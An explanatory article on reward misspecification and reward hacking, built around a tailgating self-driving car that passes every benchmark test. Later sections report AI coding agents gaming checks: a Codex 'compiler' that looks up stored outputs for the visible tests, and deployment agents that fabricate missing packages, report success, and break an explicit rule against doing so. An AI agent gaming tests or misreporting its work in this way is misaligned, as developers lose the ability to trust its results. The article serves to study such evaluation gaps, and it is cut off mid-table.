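# Undesirable AI behaviour that passes every test: reward misspecification, tailgating and how to find what is not measured

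## What does a violation test check, and what can it miss?

People who train a self-driving car or a coding assistant usually check the result with violation tests, which are explicit checks that return pass or fail on what the system did. One test for the car checks whether it hit anything. Most tests for the coding assistant are unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. A system's violation tests together make up its test suite, and a system can pass the whole suite and still behave in ways that nobody wanted. The standard example is a car that follows the vehicle ahead far too closely but never hits it.

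### Policy, trajectory, reward and objective

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and changes so as to score higher. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a critical review of 19 publications on learned driving, define it as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. One run of the policy gives a trajectory τ, the full record of situations (s), actions (a) and results. For a language-model agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files, the trajectory is the transcript. A reward function R scores each step during training, and the sum over a trajectory is the return:

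G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

Training looks for a policy with the highest possible return, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses a driving reward function with six terms. The function rewards forward progress (weight 1) and penalises overlapping with an object (20), leaving the lane (5), departing from a speed of 10 m/s (0.2), and harsh acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (0.1 each). None of these terms depends on how closely the car passes a cyclist, as long as the two don't touch.

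The intended objective is what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For driving, Knox and colleagues include progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The right balance differs between passengers, regulators and pedestrians, and between regions. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a formula conforms to all those interests.

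A common example in coding is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent receives the code as it was before a repair, along with the text of the reported issue, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of unit tests: some that failed before the repair and should now pass, and some that passed before and should still pass. The intended objective is a repair that the project's maintainers would be glad to keep, which involves much more than the tests check.

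### Reward and tests are two separate approximations

Designers write a reward function to guide training and a test suite to decide whether the trained policy is good enough. Both express the intended objective in a form a computer can evaluate, and either can be wrong independently of the other.

nuPlan, a driving benchmark, uses both pass/fail tests and graded scores. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes three of the pass/fail tests, each of which gives a car 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The car passes the first if it stays within the drivable area throughout. It passes the second if its time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) stays above 0.95 seconds. It passes the third, for comfort, only if acceleration, jerk and related quantities all stay within fixed bounds. The benchmark then combines these results with a few graded scores, such as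 progress along the route. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, calls the scoring an initial proposal, hand-tuned for nuPlan's own data and simulator.

Since the two approximations are separate, one can make up for a gap in the other. The six-term driving reward has no term for near misses, but *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* measures them in its evaluation, along with the share of time in which only braking harder than 6 m/s² would prevent a collision. The separation also makes failures harder to diagnose. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive. Only three reported the return of their trained policies, and the rest judged the policies by other measures. If a policy collides often and its return isn't reported, a reader cannot tell whether it learned badly or learned what the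 reward function encouraged.

In practice, reward design and testing often overlap. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) notes that even experts commonly arrive at a reward function by trial and error, which means adjusting it until the trained policy looks right on whatever the designer is watching. Training environments for coding agents go further and use the tests as the reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which hidden unit tests are run on the agent's final code and the outcome is the training signal. Any gap in those tests is then also a gap in the reward, and passing them after training gives no independent evidence that the gap is harmless.

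### Trajectories that pass and trajectories that people accept

Each violation test divides the trajectories a system could produce into those that pass and those that fail. Let P be the set of trajectories that pass every test in the suite, and A the set that people would accept if they knew all the relevant facts. The suite misses the trajectories that are in P but not in A, which pass every test even though people would reject them. Adding a test can only shrink P, and the trajectories it removes may be bad, good or both. There are formal reasons to doubt that any finite suite makes P and A coincide.

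The size of the part of P outside A has to be measured, and METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has measured it directly for SWE-bench Verified. It asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without telling them who or what had written each one. Even after a correction for their own inconsistency, the maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written. The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt with no chance to respond to criticism. The share therefore applies only to those tests and patches, and METR does not present it as a limit on what the models could do.

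The correction for inconsistency matters because reviewers can disagree about what belongs in A, so any count of trajectories in P but outside A depends on who is judging. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divides the merge rate for AI patches by that figure. Without the division, the merge rate is between a third and a half of the rate at which those patches pass the tests. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report similar disagreement in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. Two of them labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate passes or not, and agreed on 34. The same person was the harsher judge in all five disagreements.

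A test can also fail acceptable behaviour. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But the sample is small, and people had already screened the benchmark for tests that reject correct repairs. The error is familiar in driving. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that briefly enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. Their benchmark, NAVSIM v2, therefore ignores a violation if the human driver recorded in the same scene also committed it. They warn that this filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

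Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured what happened when the rule was carried over from testing into training. A planner called GTRS-Dense learns to score 16,384 candidate trajectories in each scene, using labels generated by the benchmark's own checks. If the human driver failed a check, the label generator marks all 16,384 candidates as passing it. In 11,237 of 103,288 training scenes, this erased a distinction between passing and failing candidates that the training would otherwise have used. Most of those cases concerned lane keeping. In the median forgiven lane-keeping scene, 14,391 candidates had failed before the rule changed them to passes. When a driver made a sensible detour, the rule thus moved good trajectories into P along with thousands that had no such justification. Guo and colleagues then briefly continued the training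 with each set of labels. Lane keeping on the affected test scenes was 2.5 to 3.5 points higher with the original labels than with the forgiving ones, but the plans were less consistent from one moment to the next, and the overall score did not separate the two versions.

### Three ways to pass

Undesirable behaviour can pass every test in a suite if it is unmeasured, meaning that no test responds to it. The corresponding fault in a reward function is a missing attribute, which is something people care about that the formula leaves out. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car rewarded for progress may learn to accelerate and brake violently because the reward has no term for the passengers' experience. In coding, METR (2025) scored agents' patches by hand for faults that included missing documentation, poor test coverage of the new code and code that is hard to maintain. A unit test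 runs the code, so it returns the same result whether or not anyone could understand the documentation.

In other cases a test does measure the relevant quality, but its threshold is too loose. Suppose a car closes on slower traffic at 10 m/s and swerves out when 10 metres remain. Its time to collision never falls below 1.0 second, so on nuPlan's test it scores as well as a car that changed lanes 100 metres earlier. The lane-keeping check in NAVSIM fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for 20 consecutive steps, about two seconds, so a car that weaves out and back every second and a half passes. The score in *Towards learning-based planning* falls by half once a car has driven more than two metres into oncoming traffic, but there is no penalty for the first two metres. Stricter limits would catch more bad driving, but they would also fail some driving that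 people regard as normal.

Harm may also need a trigger that is too rare to occur during testing. The recorded trajectories can then be perfectly acceptable even though the policy is faulty, because it would act differently in a situation that the tests never produced. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs will most likely stay hidden in 1,000. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe the same weakness in rewards in *Inverse Reward Design*. The designer makes sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, but then the agent meets a new kind of terrain. They propose treating a reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations for which it was written.

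Cao and colleagues show how much test results can depend on the choice of situations. They scored driving systems on recorded scenes, then applied the same tests and thresholds to synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a slightly different position, heading or speed, as it might after a small error of its own. For one established system, Latent TransFuser, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.2 to 77.7 and the score for lane keeping fell from 94.2 to 45.4. These were ordinary deviations a few seconds into a drive, far more common than the events that worry safety engineers most.

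A behaviour can pass in more than one of these ways. A tailgating car passes because no test checks headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed), and because tailgating does no visible damage until the driver in front brakes hard.

### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward function and the intended objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort such differences into three kinds. A reward can give the right considerations the wrong weights, use the wrong quantity for the right idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measure the right quantity over too narrow a domain, as when a city monitors traffic only on its motorways and pushes the congestion into side streets. In their simulation of a motorway junction, which rewarded average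 speed instead of shorter commutes, some trained policies stopped the car on the slip road and never let it merge. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute grew longer because the stopped car went nowhere.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward or high test scores while failing the intended objective. The stationary car is one case. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports another, in which a driving policy learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by crossing the junction through the oncoming lane. Misspecified rewards do not always lead to hacking. Of the nine that Pan and colleagues built, only five led to policies that did worse on the true objective.

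In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy (the reward actually in use) leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that "poor" needs a threshold and that the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with. If a designer flipped the sign of the true reward by mistake, for example, training would produce terrible behaviour, but hardly anyone would call it reward hacking.

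Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" and its synonym "specification gaming" because they think both unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. They prefer to speak of loopholes that a policy can learn. This seems right for driving policies. The car in the oncoming lane was optimising a reward function whose penalty applied in one lane but not in the next, and it had no concept of a traffic code to evade.

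Transcripts of language-model agents sometimes show an agent deliberately trying to get around a check, so Luo and colleagues distinguish two labels. An "unearned" pass is any pass that does not reflect the ability the task was meant to measure, which can happen when a weak test accepts a wrong answer. They label behaviour a reward-hacking violation only if the transcript shows that the agent found a concrete way around the evaluation, that it knowingly used it, and that this had a bearing on the grade. The agent's knowledge need not be shown if the act is deceptive in itself. The wider definition of reward hacking covers both labels and does not specify whether the agent or the test was at fault.

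## How can a car that tailgates pass every test?

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 12 metres behind another car going at the same speed. Nearly everyone would call this tailgating. Yet the car meets all the limits below, most of which come from real benchmarks.

### Headway and time to collision

The tailgating car's headway is 12 / 30 = 0.4 seconds, which is the time it needs to reach the spot where the other car's rear bumper is now. Its time to collision is infinite, because the closing speed is zero.

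If v is the follower's speed and u is the lead car's speed, the two measures are related as follows, as long as the follower is the faster car:

time to collision = headway × v / (v − u)

Time to collision is therefore never shorter than headway, and equals it only when the car ahead is standing still. If the car ahead is going 10% slower than the follower, the time to collision is ten times the headway. With a gap of 12 metres, the follower would have to be closing at more than 12.6 m/s to fall below nuPlan's limit of 0.95 seconds. Time to collision is a good warning of a developing impact, but it contains almost no information about how much room the follower has if something changes.

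### Six tests, two cars

We can compare the tailgating car with one that drives identically but stays 60 metres back, a headway of 2 seconds. The comfort limit in the table is the nuPlan limit given in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training driving policies with a simple reward. The lane limit is from NAVSIM, and the speed limit is an assumption.

| Check | Condition for passing | 12 m behind | 60 m behind |
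|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | No contact | No contact | No contact |
| Lane | Within 0.5 m of the lane centre | 0 m | 0 m |
| Speed | At most 120 km/h | 108 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Comfort | Acceleration between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Progress | Keeps up with traffic | 30 m each second | 30 m each second |
| Time to collision | Above 0.95 s | Infinite | Infinite |

Both cars pass every test with identical readings. They would also get the same overall score from nuPlan, because each gets full marks on every component. The score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), route completion (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by the results for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress.

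### When the car in front brakes

The difference between the two cars appears only when the driver ahead brakes hard. If that driver brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, the car stops in 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. The tailgating car can brake just as hard but starts 0.5 seconds later, after travelling another 15 metres at full speed. The gap is only 12 metres, so it hits the car ahead.

When the follower starts to brake, the lead car has already slowed to 27 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 11.25 metres. From then on both cars lose speed at the same rate, so the follower keeps closing at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) and hits the lead car 3.75 seconds later. As a general rule, if two cars have equal brakes, the headway must be at least as long as the follower's reaction time to avoid a collision.

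A test drive will probably not include such an event. Suppose drivers ahead brake this hard at random, on average once per 10,000 km. A 1,000 km test takes more than nine hours at this speed, but the chance that it contains no such event is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Benchmarks can be shorter. Val14, the set of nuPlan scenes that Jaeger and colleagues use, has 1,118 simulations of 15 seconds each. A car driving at 30 m/s in all of them would cover about 500 km, and the chance of missing the event would be 0.95.

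More testing would eventually expose this car, as would a staged emergency stop, but neither would expose a car that reacts faster. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the follower needs only 9 metres. It stops 3 metres short of the lead car, and its time to collision never falls below 1.8 seconds, so it passes nuPlan's time-to-collision test even during the emergency. It would fail the comfort test, because it has to brake at close to 6 m/s², whereas the car 60 metres back could stop at 4 m/s² with room to spare. But it would fail only in the rare emergency, and the record would show a hard stop rather than the hours of close following before it.

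The calculation assumes that both cars can brake equally hard. If the follower brakes at only 5.7 m/s² instead of 6, perhaps because of a heavier load, it needs a gap of almost 13 metres and touches the car in front. A 0.4-second headway therefore leaves very little margin, even with excellent reactions. If the brakes are equal, though, the car never collides, so no collision penalty, however large, can discourage it from tailgating. The reward omits the effect on the people ahead.

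### What tailgating does to the driver ahead

There is some evidence of that effect from ordinary traffic. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses drone recordings of a German motorway to compare tailgated drivers, who had a vehicle within 1 second behind them, with drivers whose follower was at least 3 seconds back. It pairs 81 stretches of driving of each kind in which the car in front sped up and slowed down in a similar way.

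Tailgated drivers moved closer to the car in front of them. Their mean headway was 2.48 seconds, about a third shorter than the other drivers' 3.67 seconds. (The paper's table gives the difference as 48% because it divides by the smaller number.) The study measures headway from front bumper to front bumper, so it includes the length of a car. Drivers' speeds varied about as much in both groups. On average, tailgated drivers would have needed slightly less braking to avoid a crash, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that they drove more cautiously at the shorter distance.

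This is only modest evidence of harm. A headway of 2.48 seconds isn't dangerous in itself, and a single untailgated stretch with a mean headway of almost 28 seconds raises that group's average by about 0.3 seconds. Denser traffic could also explain the difference despite the matching, since it leaves drivers less space both in front and behind. The study also didn't measure stress, which is probably what most people would object to first.

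Still, if pressure from behind does cause drivers to follow the car ahead more closely, a tailgating car reduces the safety margin between two other vehicles. Those two could then crash without the tailgating car hitting anyone, so a collision test on the tailgating car would record nothing.

### When tailgating pays

A policy trained by reinforcement learning will tend to tailgate if doing so raises its return. One way this could happen is through cut-ins. Other drivers move into a large gap, the car has to slow down to open a new one, and it loses progress. Suppose that following closely prevents enough cut-ins to gain 0.02 units of reward per kilometre, and that it leads to one crash per 10,000 km, as it would for the car with the 0.5-second reaction time. If the crash penalty is C, then:

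net gain per km = 0.02 − C / 10,000

Tailgating gains the car 0.01 reward per kilometre when the penalty is 100 and loses it 0.08 when the penalty is 1,000, with a break-even point at 200. A designer could find this break-even point before training by comparing the returns of the two driving styles. It is hard to find from the reward function alone because it depends on a crash rate and a cut-in rate that are not in the formula.

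Raising the penalty works only for the car that sometimes crashes. The car that reacts faster has a crash rate of zero, so its net gain is 0.02 per kilometre however large the penalty C is. A policy that learns to react faster during training therefore loses the only reason the reward gave it to keep its distance.

Jaeger and colleagues also warn that if the penalty for ending a run badly is too large, it punishes the car for starting to drive at all, since an untrained policy crashes constantly. They set the penalty at 1 for a collision. The larger loss comes from the run ending, because the car forfeits whatever it had left to earn out of a total of 100 for the whole route. Ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards, a crash at the start therefore reduces the car's total reward by about 101, and a crash just before the finish reduces it by little more than 1.

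Jaeger and colleagues found a version of this problem in nuPlan, where a car can complete its route before the 15-second simulation ends and then get no more reward. Policies became aggressive to make short-term progress and put less weight on avoiding collisions. In response, they added a small constant reward for every moment that the car keeps going without a serious violation.

### What real driving rewards contain

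Some published rewards have no term that depends on following distance. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated drivers by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other. Each driver receives 1.0 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road. On 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, 99.81% of drivers reached their goals and 0.44% collided.

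Two drivers who reach the same goal without touching anything get the same reward, whether their headway was 0.4 seconds or 4. The run also continues after a collision, so a driver who hits another car once and still reaches the goal ends with 0.25, which is better than the 0 for waiting safely until the nine seconds run out. Cornelisse and colleagues find more collisions where goals are far away and drivers try to squeeze past others to arrive in time. It is unknown whether their drivers tailgate, because the evaluation counts goals, collisions, departures from the road and drivers who didn't arrive, none of which would reveal it. Cornelisse and colleagues also say it is unclear how closely the behaviour resembles that of real road users.

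CaRL's reward contains many more safeguards. The car earns reward only for completing its route, and that reward shrinks when it speeds, strays from the centre of its lane, drives uncomfortably or fails a time-to-collision check. The check projects every vehicle forward by one second at constant speed, in steps of 0.2 seconds. If the car's outline overlaps another vehicle's in the projection, the training program halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps in CARLA, a driving simulator, or for the rest of the run in nuPlan.

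For the two cars on the motorway, the projection moves both forward 30 metres, so the gap stays at 12 metres and there is no penalty. The result would be the same with a gap of one metre. When the lead car brakes and the follower closes at 3 m/s, the check responds only once the gap is below about 3 metres, roughly a second before the crash. However, Jaeger and colleagues limited their work on CaRL to urban driving at up to 80 km/h and list high-speed motorway driving among the things they did not consider.

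They also had a reason to keep the reward simple. Rewards that add up many hand-written rules can create loopholes. One popular design, Roach, rewards a car for standing still at a red light, and some policies trained on it learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data for each training update, the driving score of policies trained on Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, while the score with CaRL's simpler reward rose from 21 to 38. This explains why a competent designer might hesitate to add a term for following distance, though it doesn't show that such a term would do the same damage.

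Other designs do include following distance. Jaeger and colleagues reconstructed the reward of Think2Drive, an earlier driving policy, in which the car earns most by matching a target speed. That target depends on the distance d, in metres, to the vehicle ahead:

target speed = 0.8 × speed limit × (d − 8) / 12.5

The last factor cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the target is zero at 8 metres and reaches its full value at 20.5 metres. On a road where the full target is 30 m/s, the tailgating car at 12 metres would have a target of only 9.6 m/s. Its speed reward would fall from 1 to −1.7, which would give it a strong incentive to drop back.

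However, the rule specifies the gap in metres, while headway is measured in seconds. A gap of 20.5 metres earns the full reward at any speed. At 8 m/s that is a comfortable headway of 2.6 seconds, but at 30 m/s it is only 0.68 seconds, so the car could satisfy the rule and still be tailgating.

Benchmarks can score following distance too. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator and a set of driving tasks, some of which require a car to follow another without knowing where that car is going. In these tasks, how far the car is from a safe following margin, measured in seconds, has a weight of 0.3 in the total score, and progress, obedience to road rules and human-like driving make up the other 0.7. A car that got nothing for following distance could still score 0.7 out of 1, and a ranking by total score might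 not reveal why it lost the rest. The benchmark's turning tasks do not score following distance.

### How close is too close?

To turn headway into a pass/fail test, a designer has to choose a number, and the law doesn't always supply one. California forbids drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". A court can apply that standard to a particular road on a particular day, but a computer can't check it without further instructions. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) observe that writing specifications for automated decisions often raises "contentious questions of law and policy" that have no agreed answer. They propose investigating a system's decisions after something has gone wrong, by working out what it would have done had the facts been different.

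Drivers on German motorways face a fine if their headway falls below 0.9 seconds, which is 27 metres at 30 m/s. At that speed, the two-second rule would require 60 metres, and the three seconds recommended in some driving manuals would require 90. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a mean motorway headway of 1.42 seconds, or about 43 metres, which is shorter than both recommendations. A test that required two seconds would therefore fail a car that drove at the human average, while one that required only 0.9 seconds would pass a good deal of driving that instructors warn against.

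The rules for human drivers also allow for human reactions. Liu, Wang and colleagues use 1.5 seconds as the time a surprised driver needs to start braking. If both cars brake equally well, a two-second headway then leaves half a second of margin. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds could stop safely with a much shorter gap, provided the gap allows for unequal brakes, and an engineer could argue that shorter gaps would let more vehicles use the road. But the driver in front sees a car close behind and can't tell how fast it reacts. Stopping distances alone can't settle how much that driver's comfort should count, because that depends on the intended objective.

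### The opposite fault

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulated version of a University of Michigan test site. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the results concern its driving decisions, not its perception. They defined 14 basic skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic, and ran every test case three times. The system passed a skill only if it had no collision in any run, and it passed six of the 14.

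One of the six was following. In 120 runs, a lead car pulled away from rest, held a steady speed and then braked to a stop, sometimes as hard as 7 m/s². Autoware never touched it. It did, however, stay absurdly far back. The researchers recorded the shortest headway in the steady part of each run, and the median of these was 8.51 seconds, with a range from 5.54 to 9.40. When it began to brake for the stopping car, it was typically still 41 metres away, although its normal speed on an empty road was only 8.3 m/s. If every car drove like this, a lane could carry at most 423 vehicles an hour, against roughly 2,500 at the human average of 1.42 seconds. (Both figures ignore the length of the cars, which would lower them further.)

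The car passed these runs, and it would also have passed at the other extreme. A car following 0.4 seconds behind with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would have stopped in time in every run. The staged braking would have caught only the car that takes 0.5 seconds to react.

This assessment detected the problem because Liu, Wang and colleagues also sorted each run into one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. They count a headway below 0.5 seconds as aggressive, 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal and above 3 seconds as ultra-conservative. All 120 runs were ultra-conservative. The categories don't affect whether the system passes, so a list of passes and failures would not show them.

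Autoware also drove too boldly in tests of another skill that it passed. In 108 runs, a car in the next lane drifted into Autoware's lane just ahead of it, again without a collision. Yet in 55 of the runs the gap shrank to less than a fifth of its starting size, which Liu, Wang and colleagues class as aggressive. They chose that boundary by engineering judgement, and a different one would change the count. But in 31 runs, Autoware's front end moved past the rear of the drifting car, so the two were partly side by side. Autoware had reacted within 0.2 seconds every time.

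## Where else has undesirable behaviour passed the tests, and does it grow with capability?

Driving is one of many fields where systems have scored well by doing something nobody wanted. The best-known early example is a boat race in a video game.

### A boat race and a motorway junction

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time they came back. It scored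 20% more than human players on average, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

The score didn't measure whether the boat finished the race. Because that score served as both reward and test, the benchmark couldn't reveal the fault, although anyone watching the boat would have noticed it within seconds. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

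The car that stops on the slip road and never merges comes from a more systematic study by Pan and colleagues. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a "true" reward used only for evaluation. Then they varied the size of the neural network that made the decisions by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

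For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. At the motorway junction, small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car instead. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In both the boat race and the junction, the reward left out something people cared about (finishing the race, or the time each journey takes).

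Some of the other failures are more debatable. In the COVID-19 simulation, the flawed reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political backlash. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. It counts as a failure only because the true reward also accounts for how unpopular restrictions are when they are imposed before the public sees any sign of an outbreak.

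In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. At those prices, it must have used more than 4,200 extra units of insulin for every visit it avoided. Patients who pay for their own insulin might object to that more than well-insured patients would.

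Factors other than network size also mattered. Finer control over the car's acceleration left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. In Riverraid, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. Another Riverraid reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Under this reward, larger networks generally got better game scores, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints.

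It would also have been hard to spot the bad rewards in advance by checking whether they usually agreed with the true ones, because in most cases the two were strongly positively correlated, even for policies that exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small network that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

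Later researchers have used the junction to test remedies, including those in *Correlated Proxies*, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports evidence of a size threshold, this time in language models. In its coding environment, visible reward hacking appears only above a certain model size, together with signs that the model can predict what the checker will accept. But that ability doesn't fully determine behaviour. One version of Llama 3 showed the strongest signs of it among the models compared, yet hacked less often than the other models tuned to follow instructions.

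### Software that passes only the visible tests

Coding agents can write more code than a developer has time to read, so developers often rely on tests to decide whether to accept it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading those tests can be. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines.

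The agent receives a written specification and a suite of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second, held-out suite combines the features and stays hidden from the agent. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group the results and filter them in separate queries, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference solution passes both suites. The measure is then:

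gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of about 43 to 48 percentage points between the two under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried. A search strategy decides which drafts the agent develops further. OpenAI's Codex did best on held-out tests with a strategy called AIDE, which branches out from the highest-scoring draft, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with the same strategy.

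The gap also grew with the length of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

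One Codex run shows how a gap that large can arise. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. This lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search strategy selected the lookup program because its visible score was higher.

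Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature and never made the parts work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. The compiler and the database both passed because the visible tests never produced the situation that would have exposed them. That situation is ordinary use, such as compiling a program that isn't in the tests, whereas with tailgating it is a rare emergency.

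Showing the agent harder tests sometimes narrows the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added combined queries to the database's visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. When they did the same for the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Harder tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has no reason to, and to help much less when the work is too hard for it.

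The held-out tests are finite too, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A small gap shows only that a program handles the combinations in that suite, not that it is correct.

SpecBench also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had used a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of which the compiler passes. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, which leaves about 50 held-out failures. Nearly all of these involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it didn't measure whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. The held-out tests revealed the fault because 61 of them use invalid programs. A fault that neither the visible nor the held-out tests cover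 would produce no gap between the two pass rates.

### Agents that fabricate a missing package

Most software needs other packages to run, and people now use agents to find and install them. These agents often treat passing tests as proof that the installation works. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) examines what happens when a correct installation is impossible. Matter wrote four small projects, each needing a package that the agent can't legitimately get, such as one on a company server it cannot reach. The right response is to report the problem. The tests can pass only if the agent fabricates a substitute package or changes the tests.

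Matter first tried two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, without any rule against substitutes. In almost every run, the agent tried to install the package, failed, and then wrote a fake version that let the tests run without the real functions. Both systems usually reported success.

Repo2Run's own check was too loose, because it confirms that the testing tool can find the project's tests but doesn't run them. Running them wouldn't have been enough either, because no test checks where a package came from.

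A direct instruction reduced fabrication in one experiment but did not stop it. Matter told the agent in SetupX not to write its own replacement for a missing package, and to report that the installation was impossible. With this rule in the prompt, the agent fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. When the rule was in the project's documentation instead, the agent fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because in many runs it never opened the file. In a later comparison, it fabricated the package in all 12 runs with the rule in the prompt, so the reduction in the first experiment may not be reliable.

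Some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. One reasoned that its fake package was not really a stub, because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

Matter then built a simpler agent to compare remedies. The table shows in how many of 16 runs the agent fabricated a package with each of two language models.

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
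| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
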